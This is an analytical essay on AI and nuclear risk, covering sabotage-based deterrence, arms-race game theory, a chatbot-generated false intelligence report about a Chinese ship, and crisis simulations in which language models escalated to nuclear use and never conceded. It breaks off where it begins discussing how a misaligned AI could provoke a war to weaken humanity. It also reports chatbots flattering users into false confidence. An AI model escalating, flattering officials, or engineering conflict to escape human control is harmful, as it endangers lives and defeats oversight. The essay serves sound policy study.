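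Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, question whether superintelligence would bring domination. When they wrote in April 2025, China was only about six months behind the United States, and they thought it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A commenter on their article accepts that a small gap gives states less reason for sabotage, but warns that six months could matter a great deal once AI was improving itself. The commenter also counts theft as a kind of sabotage, because it reduces the leader's advantage. Theft may be the most peaceful option for a state that is falling behind, and better security at the laboratories would remove that option.

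MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests, because it threatens to wreck a project before it succeeds rather than to punish an attack afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which is a closer match, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Neither could Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007, when Israel bombed their reactors. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before the first Chinese test in 1964 and decided against it. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme to stop the rival from getting stronger.

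### The steps of escalation

MAIM relies on an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe. The targeted state can back down at each step, and the state taking the steps can find out whether the milder ones are enough.

The escalation ladder starts with spying, which governments already do, and goes on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, doubts that such sabotage would achieve much. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, and if something goes wrong, they can restart from the last good copy.

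Open cyberattacks come next, and some of them might destroy hardware. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian machines for enriching uranium. By Abecassis's figures, it probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips would be harder to hit all at once because they have different designs and belong to different companies, and an operator who noticed the attack could turn off the power.

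After that, a state could attack data centres with bombs, missiles or drones. If this failed too, it could attack targets that had nothing to do with AI. Abecassis considers that last step especially dangerous because it changes the kind of threat. Sabotage is "deterrence by denial", which is meant to convince a rival that its project will fail. Attacks on other targets are "deterrence by punishment", which tends to escalate further. A state whose sabotage only causes delays will be tempted to turn to punishment.

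In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Development slowed on both sides but continued, and Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped it altogether. These are a few games with invented rules, but they suggest that a long campaign of mutual sabotage is at least as likely as either peace or open war. Such a campaign would give two nuclear powers many chances to misjudge each other.

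### Red lines and hidden projects

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it and the state making the threat can see when that happens. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI progress comes in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, so a government can approach a recursion without ever clearly starting one. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing", as does Abecassis. It is a serious problem in late 2026, when AI does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories and nobody can say exactly where assistance ends and a recursion begins.

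Abecassis adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to detect it and respond. Drawing the line earlier doesn't solve the problem, because developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model can also gain abilities after training, when people give it better tools.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be. Nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid, but states do often deter each other with vague threats and clarify them in private.

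Hidden projects are a further difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a state might build data centres underground or spread its training runs across many ordinary ones. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the data centres now needed for frontier AI can't easily be put underground because they are too large and give off too much heat. That holds for today's methods, but if researchers found a way to train superintelligence on much less hardware, a rival would no longer know what to attack and might suspect every data centre in the country.

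The proposal's supporters would deal with this through inspections and chips that report their location. They argue that the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept such measures. Abecassis finds the argument circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, yet it needs the threat to get inspections accepted. The argument may be less circular than that, since spies would provide some information from the start. A government could threaten to act on its suspicions and offer inspections as a way for its rival to disprove them.

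Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the plants that make advanced chips or to large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to watch and attack. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, made a similar proposal that countries jointly ban frontier AI development and be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter". An early red line would make violations much clearer, but states would give up many benefits of advanced AI and would have to agree to the line before they felt the danger.

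### Whether the threat would work

Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that under MAIM a state loses its AI project whether it gives in or refuses and suffers sabotage. If the sabotage has an 80% chance of succeeding, a state that refuses keeps a 20% chance of winning the race and otherwise ends up little worse off than if it had given in, so a determined government would carry on.

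Hendrycks and Khoja reply that refusing would harm the state in other ways. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. It would also reveal that it was set on dominance, and its rivals could then justifiably consider "sober next steps", which Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify. If those steps include bombing, deterring a determined state ultimately depends on a willingness to fight a nuclear power.

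MAIM's threat of sabotage is least credible when China makes it against the United States. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for nuclear retaliation against a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China could not be sure that an attack on American AI projects would fall below that threshold, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be riskier still. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American superintelligence rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same US policy to show that vague threats can work, but it is also a reason to doubt MAIM, because it could deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

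The same policy reduces the chance of preventive war, as long as both sides understand it, because a state too frightened of retaliation to attack data centres will not start a war over them. MAIM depends on believable threats, but the more believable they become, the more likely states are to carry them out by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to see a bid for superintelligence as something close to an act of war. That would give governments a justification for attacking that they now lack, and they might use it against a project whose purpose they had misread.

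Hendrycks and Khoja answer many objections of this kind by saying that the danger comes from the race itself, and that MAIM only tries to impose some order on it. This is partly fair, since poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. This is a large concession, because Russia has one of the two biggest nuclear arsenals and the least to gain from a bargain between Washington and Beijing.

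### Whether AI projects should stay vulnerable

MAIM requires states to leave their AI projects open to attack, much as a Cold War treaty limited missile defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable. But laboratories have strong reasons to secure their projects, since they also need protection from criminals and from spies who want to steal their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

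Wildeford and Delaney describe a deliberate version of this, in which the United States hardens its projects, hides how advanced they are and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They admit that this would be risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would keep an American victory possible. China would presumably see the policy as confirmation of its fears.

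Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the fear that drives states to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, and draws on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough and catch up later has much less reason to start a war over it. This seems a better basis for stability than mutual sabotage, provided the state that comes second can recover. Resilience would not reassure the loser if superintelligence gave the winner control within weeks.

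### The "suicide region"

Nuclear deterrence works partly because war would be so terrible. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this restraint is absent from a race to AGI, where rational states would take the risk no matter how terrible the possible outcome.

Tan starts with a state considering a nuclear first strike. Let $p$ be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, $V$ the value of winning, $D$ the damage if the strike fails and the enemy retaliates, and $I$ the cost of making the attempt. If waiting is safe and worth zero, the state is indifferent between striking and waiting when

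$$pV - (1-p)D - I = 0$$

which gives the smallest prize that would justify a strike:

$$V = \frac{I + (1-p)D}{p}$$

With $I = 1$ and $D = 100$, the prize must be worth about 12 for the state to strike if the chance of success, $p$, is 90%, and 910 if it is 10%. A larger $D$ raises this threshold, so fear of retaliation holds the state back. Anything that raises $p$, such as AI that can find mobile launchers, weakens that restraint.

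In the AGI race, two states each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Let $q$ be the chance that the AGI is safe. If it is, the state that deployed it gets nearly all of the prize. If it isn't, both states suffer the damage $D$, whichever of them deployed it. With a winner who takes everything, the payoffs are

$$\text{leading} = qV - (1-q)D - I$$

$$\text{following} = -(1-q)D$$

The damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever $V$ is greater than $I/q$, even if $D$ stands for human extinction. The table compares the two thresholds, again with $I = 1$ and $D = 100$.

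| Chance of success ($p$ or $q$) | Smallest prize that justifies a nuclear first strike | Smallest prize that makes a state deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 12 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 10% | 910 | 10 |

The nuclear column also shows how large the AGI prize must be for deployment to be worth the risk to the state that deploys it. Tan calls the range between the two columns the "suicide region". For example, if the prize is 20 and the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, leading is worth 10 − 50 − 1 = −41 and following is worth −50. Both states therefore prefer to lead, even though leading has a large expected loss.

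The result is more extreme if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. With the same costs, it would deploy even an AGI worth nothing, just to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one, so a greater fear of disaster would make it hurry.

### Whether the restraint really disappears

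Tan's algebra is correct, but the contrast with nuclear weapons comes from an assumption about what happens if a state waits. Tan assumes that the enemy will not attack in the nuclear case, but that the rival is certain to deploy in the AGI case. The comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys and both get zero, which is far better than −41 or −50.

It is easy to put it back. Let $r$ be the chance that the rival will deploy an equally risky AGI if this state waits. The state should then deploy only if

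$$V > \frac{I + (1-r)(1-q)D}{q}$$

This equals Tan's threshold for AGI at $r = 1$ and the nuclear threshold at $r = 0$. With $q$ at 50% and the other numbers as before, the prize must be worth 2 if the rival is certain to deploy, 12 if the chance is 90%, and 52 if it is 50%. So the size of the disaster stops mattering only when each side is certain that the other will deploy. Nuclear powers face the same problem in a crisis, because waiting is no longer safe for a government that is certain the enemy is about to strike.

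Other models of the AGI race allow for restraint. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND found that both states can stably hold back if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once it is under way each side should expect the other to go ahead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also concludes that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. These results differ mostly over $r$, and algebra can't establish how likely a government is to hold back.

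Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer developers work on it, but gives both sides the same $q$ when comparing leading with following. If the rival needs another two years and its AGI then has a 60% chance of being safe, waiting is worth −40 instead of −50. Deploying today then makes sense only if the prize exceeds 22, compared with 2 in the original example. A state with a comfortable lead therefore has good reason to slow down, even if its rival will certainly deploy later.

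In the example with a 50% chance of safety, Tan's formula implies that sharing the prize would stop competition from causing premature deployment only if the loser received at least 49.5% of the value. Inspections would calm both sides while neither was close to AGI. Near the end, however, they could reveal that one side was about to win, and Tan expects the other would then rush to deploy an unsafe system.

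The model leaves out the option of attacking the rival. Suppose leaders consider domination and nuclear war equally bad, and an attack would reliably end the rival's AI project. Ignoring smaller harms, they should attack only if attacking is less likely to lead to nuclear war than waiting is to lead to domination. If they think domination is half as bad as nuclear war, a 40% chance of domination would justify at most a 20% chance of nuclear war. An attack that only delayed the rival by a year would justify much less risk. Few leaders would make this calculation explicitly, but it shows how much the decision to attack depends on what they believe about AI.

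### How likely an attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash 2025), examines three scenarios in which pressure to act early might lead to war. It concludes that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

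A state may be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One explanation is that a state trying to prevent a monopoly must risk war over something that does not exist yet, while a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it in the attack. The United States is a partial counterexample, since it did not go to war to keep its early monopoly on nuclear weapons. But it had few bombs for much of that time, and a state with AGI might expect a much easier victory.

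In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) concludes from *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the paper's later version, that a race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build it. He sees a dilemma in whether to tell officials how much AI might change the world, since knowing could make them readier to attack but not knowing could leave them unprepared. Cotton-Barratt favors telling them, because a peace that depends on ignorance could end as soon as somebody worked out the situation.

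*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The two leading AI powers also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

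It is also unclear whether the United States and China are both racing. According to Rendall and colleagues, neither country shows the level of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be strange if it believed that coming second meant subjugation. In the formula above, $r$ is well below 1, but it could rise if American talk of a race convinced Beijing that it had to join one.

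Rendall and colleagues answer these doubts with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba. They think states would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, meaning that it was improving rapidly through AI's own research. The comparison only partly supports their view. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike that some advisers wanted, and the crisis ended in a bargain. Spy planes had also photographed the missiles, so it was clear what the dispute was about. A government worried about a rival's AI would have less certain evidence and no obvious equivalent of a blockade.

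Disbelief in superintelligence is probably the least durable of the reasons for doubt. AI progress since 2025 has made superintelligence harder to dismiss, and a government could change its mind within months after a striking demonstration. Nuclear deterrence should last longer, but it would still allow cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, which are much more likely than a deliberate attack on a nuclear power's territory. Rendall and colleagues point out that covert sabotage is also dangerous, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems, and so overestimate its chances.

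AI may be more likely to contribute to a war that has other causes. The obvious place for such a war is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. China already has political reasons to want the island, and a blockade would slow American AI without an attack on American data centres. If Chinese leaders also believed that the United States was a year from superintelligence, they would have a reason to act soon instead of waiting for better odds. American leaders who believed the same thing would have more reason to fight for the island.

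## How AI could cause mistakes in a nuclear crisis

A nuclear war could also start by mistake between governments that both wanted to avoid one. AI could contribute without controlling any weapon, by giving people wrong information, making them too sure of it or leaving them less time to question it. *AI and the absurdity of nuclear deterrence* (2026), from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), finds no government that advocates letting AI make launch decisions. But it notes that armed forces already use AI to identify missile launches, analyse sensor data and model escalation.

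In a crisis, information passes from sensors to analysts, advisers, and then a leader. AI can introduce an error at any stage, and people at later stages may have no way to notice it.

### Sensors and false alarms

Most warnings of nuclear attack are false because attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on one day of a severe crisis is 1 in 10,000, and a satellite system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. An alarm from that system has only about a 9% chance of being real. If a radar network with the same error rates also reports an attack, the chance rises to 99%, as long as the two systems' errors are independent. This is why the United States wants warning to come from two independent kinds of sensor.

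AI could weaken that independence. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw could make it falsely detect missiles in both. The table is based on the assumption that, with a shared model, one in ten false alarms on either sensor comes with a false alarm on the other.

| Who interprets the data | Chance the attack is real after an alarm from one sensor | After alarms from both |
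|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, each with a false alarm one day in 1,000 | 9% | 99% |
| One AI with the same rate of false alarms | 9% | 50% |
| One AI with a false alarm one day in 10,000 | 50% | 91% |

In the last row, the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes with each sensor, yet a double alarm is less trustworthy than it was with separate systems. The numbers are invented, but a government that improved each part of its warning system with the same software could run into this problem without noticing.

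On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the error. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits Petrov's instinct more than formal protocol, and calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI would have reached the same conclusion. A good image-recognition system might have identified the sunlight, leaving Petrov with no decision to make. But its designers would probably have needed to know about the problem before they could train the system to recognise it.

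Any AI that interprets warnings learns mostly from peacetime data. In a crisis, governments disperse their launchers, jam radars and put bombers in the air, so the system has to interpret behaviour it has hardly seen before. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes this difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the key challenges.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to the report, which circulated across the US military, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the incident in September, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

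The mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). A newsletter's retelling of the CNN story, Brittiney V's *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), adds that the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret signals intelligence. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. If that is right, the second use may have done as much harm as the first, because officers expect a report in that format to have been checked.

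The military made plans to intercept the ship. According to the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two others said military aircraft were in the air.

Accounts of the CNN story differ on who caught the error. According to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP article carried by The Straits Times, officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the operation. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at a special operations command, who found that AI had generated the report. In both accounts, someone checked the claim before any boarding took place.

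Nearly everything known about the incident comes from unnamed sources. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the name of the chatbot is not public.

The remark about a war is one person's judgement and is probably too strong. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious incident, and people might have died if the crew had resisted, but both governments would have had many chances to stop before it became a war. It is more worrying that the claim spread so far before anyone checked it. No sensor had failed and no enemy had planted false data. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) stresses that people were directly supervising the AI, and complains that cases like this one get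 too little attention in public debate about rogue AI.

Opportunities for such mistakes will increase. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up the US military's use of AI. According to a memo quoted by CNN, the strategy is meant to give three million civilian and military personnel direct access to leading models, including for classified work. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards.

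### Why people stop checking

People tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear safety. Even when a system is highly accurate, experts who use it check less themselves, consider fewer explanations and become worse at noticing when it fails.

If analysts trust a better system more and catch fewer of its errors, much of its benefit can be lost. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of its answers wrong and analysts catch nine in ten of those errors, so that 0.1% of its answers contain unnoticed errors. A new version makes a tenth as many errors, but analysts trust it more and catch one in ten. The share of answers with unnoticed errors falls only to 0.09%. If analysts also ask the new version twice as many questions because it is so good, they miss nearly twice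 as many errors as they did with the old one.

Defense One (2026) describes two studies of people using chatbots. Researchers at Wharton, a business school, found what they called "cognitive surrender": users spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot tended to agree with its users, which made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth.

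That tendency would matter most among a leader's advisers. If an official already suspects an attack and asks an AI for signs of one, the answer will probably contain some. Several officials could ask the same model similar questions, then meet and find that they all agree. The leader might mistake what is closer to a single opinion for several independent ones.

### Language models in simulated crises

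In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models as national leaders. In each simulation, one model led all eight fictional countries. All five models, which are now very old, showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other. The players in each game led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

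In each turn, the models assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's action until both had chosen. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw each action described in words, without a number showing how extreme it was.

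The side that escalated further usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game. Any nuclear-level action, even one that was only a signal, had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher. The side that had the accident knew it was unintended, but its rival did not.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2 playing itself. The table gives results for each model.

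| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or went beyond threatening a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. The other two wars were accidental: GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a large campaign of nuclear strikes in another, and accidents turned both into all-out war.

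Rivals reduced their level of escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves. The models could have made concessions, from minor ones to complete surrender, but none did in 21 games, even when they were losing badly.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models, while with one it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. The other models had come to predict restraint from it. In one game, Gemini described GPT-5.2 as often making threats without acting on them and predicted a conventional attack, just before GPT-5.2 launched its nuclear campaign. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

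### Whether a game predicts real advice

The 95% figure is a poor guide to how often a model would recommend using nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The game's rules rewarded escalation, and its conditions for winning did not count civilian deaths. The prompts also described one leader as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk. A model that played this game well would sometimes use nuclear weapons.

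The accidents also made the games more violent. A critical essay, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that they could only escalate an action, and only once it had reached the nuclear level. A side that makes ten nuclear-level moves, each with a 10% chance of an accident, has a 65% chance of at least one. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Payne's rates of all-out war include accidents, so the rates of tactical use may include some as well.

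The rules do not fully explain the models' behavior, since all three played by the same rules and behaved very differently. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. This comparison is more useful than a rate of nuclear use alone, because it includes a human baseline.

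Leo Keay takes a more moderate view in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Keay argues that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay's own simulations run specific scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times. The model first receives material on doctrine, past crises and human war games, and must explicitly weigh escalation against restraint.

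In these simulations, nuclear weapons usually appeared when one side was about to lose a regional war, not when its survival was at stake. Their use was mostly limited to military purposes, and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Keay says that human exercises led to similar conclusions, but the model had been given lessons from human war games, so this agreement supports the results less than it seems to. Keay also doesn't report how often nuclear weapons were used, so it is hard to tell how much the results differ from Payne's. Both Keay and Payne found that models would use nuclear weapons in a limited way to avoid a conventional defeat.

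Advising a leader also differs from playing one. A player chooses an action, while an adviser answers questions from someone who may already have a preference. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user might encourage restraint in a cautious president and escalation in an angry one.

The most useful result from the games may be how much a model's behaviour can change with its circumstances. An agency that had tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline would have thought it very cautious, perhaps too cautious, but real nuclear crises have deadlines. All three models Payne tested have since been superseded, and 21 games is a small sample, but nobody should assume that a newer model is consistent without testing it under pressure.

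### When the information is accurate

Better information would not prevent every mistake. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, that today's AI could lead to nuclear war by amplifying ordinary human weaknesses. One of these is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

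In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, the United States could end the war sooner, with no further deaths among its own troops, by dropping a nuclear weapon on a major city. Among people told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to the ground war. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6%, among those told it would kill 2 million.

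The participants, who had accurate casualty figures throughout, later saw both nuclear strikes side by side. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but support for using either one rose to 40%, because killing 100,000 now looked like the moderate choice.

AI planning software can produce many options quickly. If a president sees five nuclear strikes of different sizes, the smallest may look humane by comparison. Slovic and Lin have a similar worry about a Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options. They also worry that warnings, images and interpretations can arrive faster than people can absorb them.

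In one example, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees this as a possible sign of preparations for an attack. But a government that fears a disarming strike would also move its launchers, to protect them, and the sensor data may not show which explanation is right.

The experiment is good evidence about how the public thinks, but weaker evidence about leaders, who would have advisers and would have to face the consequences. Iran also could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so fear of that did not affect the answers. The claim that AI would make these weaknesses worse is plausible, but the survey didn't test it because no AI took part.

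### How AI could prevent mistakes

AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely. It might recognise false alarms that people miss, such as those caused by sunlight on clouds. It could compare a supposed attack with thousands of past missile tests, or list innocent explanations that a frightened official had not considered. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes the view that people are the greater danger.

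Keay thinks AI is more useful for exploring how a crisis could develop than for predicting what will happen. Nuclear strategy rests on a few historical crises and a limited number of war games, and leaders who are overconfident in a simple theory of how a war will unfold can make terrible decisions. Officials could use AI to simulate thousands of crises in peacetime and find out which of their plans tend to get out of control. This seems fairly safe, because people would have months to argue about the results.

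During a crisis, the main benefit of AI would be to give the president more time to decide. If officials need ten minutes to interpret a warning and brief the president, AI that halved that time would give the president five more minutes. But missiles from nearby submarines would usually arrive too soon today for a government to launch on warning, and faster analysis could tempt it to try, making accidental war more likely.

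Whether AI helps therefore depends largely on how governments use it. An AI that checks warnings for errors and cannot raise an alarm itself would probably make the system safer. It would still need to be accurate enough not to lead officials to dismiss a real attack, since a state that seemed likely to make that mistake would be easier to attack. An AI that produces the first interpretation that everybody else works from would be much riskier.

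### What governments have promised

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is one of the broadest such promises, and the word "informing" extends it to some of the analysis that reaches a leader. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. Both are statements of policy that a later government could change.

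China made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover the information used to make that decision, and it is not a treaty.

Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea did not join either statement. According to NUS Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, Russia refused until January 2025 to discuss reducing any nuclear risk, including risk from AI, unless the talks also covered Ukraine. The three-way dialogue announced in Shenzhen in November 2026 might give Russia an opportunity. Chatham House suggests extending the agreement between Biden and Xi to all nuclear-armed states, or having each make its own declaration if a joint one is too difficult.

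None of these promises settles what human control means. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a set of conference slides, Herbert Lin notes that many countries have made some kind of commitment to keep a human "in the loop" and asks how to define the phrase. A president who has six minutes to approve a plan and knows only what is in an AI summary is still in the loop, as was the analyst who asked about the Chinese ship.

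Other governments also can't check whether a state is keeping its promise. Satellite images can show silos but not the software a command centre is running. Some states may also prefer to be vague. Payne mentions experimental research suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because people have less control. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might see this as an advantage.

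A promise of human control would help little once a mistake had caused an incident. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a direct channel for reporting AI incidents, which Trump and Xi were expected to consider in Shenzhen. The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, which still operate around the clock. With such a channel, American officials could have asked Beijing about the ship's cargo. They might not have believed the answer, but by asking they would have warned China that a boarding was possible and given both sides a reason to wait.

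### AI-informed fail-safe reviews

Governments can look for mistakes in their own systems without an agreement with their rivals. In a fail-safe review, independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear forces and related systems for ways that an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised person could lead to nuclear use. The United States did one in the early 1990s. In the 2024 survey, the median nuclear expert thought reviews by every nuclear-armed state would cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth.

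The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Since few people know both nuclear operations and advanced AI, a review would need experts in each.

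An AI-informed review would first have to find out where AI is used. Listing the software in the nuclear command system would not be enough, because AI also affects intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the news that leaders read. The chatbot in the ship incident was probably not part of any nuclear system, yet it produced a false report about nuclear weapons that commanders were ready to act on.

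Reviewers could trace a warning from its source to the president and note who can still see the original data at each stage. They could check whether two supposedly independent sensors rely on the same model. They could also insert a false report into an exercise, without telling the participants, and measure how far it gets and how long it takes somebody to question it. If analysts had 20 minutes to check the report in the exercise but would have only two in a real attack, the result would be far too optimistic.

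The models would also need testing under crisis conditions. Payne's results suggest running the same scenario with and without a deadline, and the research on agreeable chatbots suggests asking the same question once as a worried official and once as a sceptical one. If the answers differed much, the model should not advise anyone about a nuclear attack.

Secrecy would make all this difficult. Reviewers would need access to some of a country's most closely guarded systems, and to details of commercial models that companies would rather not share. Foreign governments would see little of the results, so a review would do more to make a country's forces safe than to convince its rivals that they were. Companies also now release new models every few months, so a two-year review could describe software that the military had already replaced. Some of the tests would have to be repeated on every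 significant update before anyone used it for nuclear warning or advice.

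## Whether misaligned AI could use nuclear weapons against humanity

A misaligned AI could plausibly help start a nuclear war. The war would probably not kill everyone, and an AI that still needed people to run its power stations and chip plants would usually have good reason to avoid it. But an AI could cause a war unintentionally, and even a war that fell far short of human extinction could leave people too weak to resist the AI.

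### How an AI could cause a war

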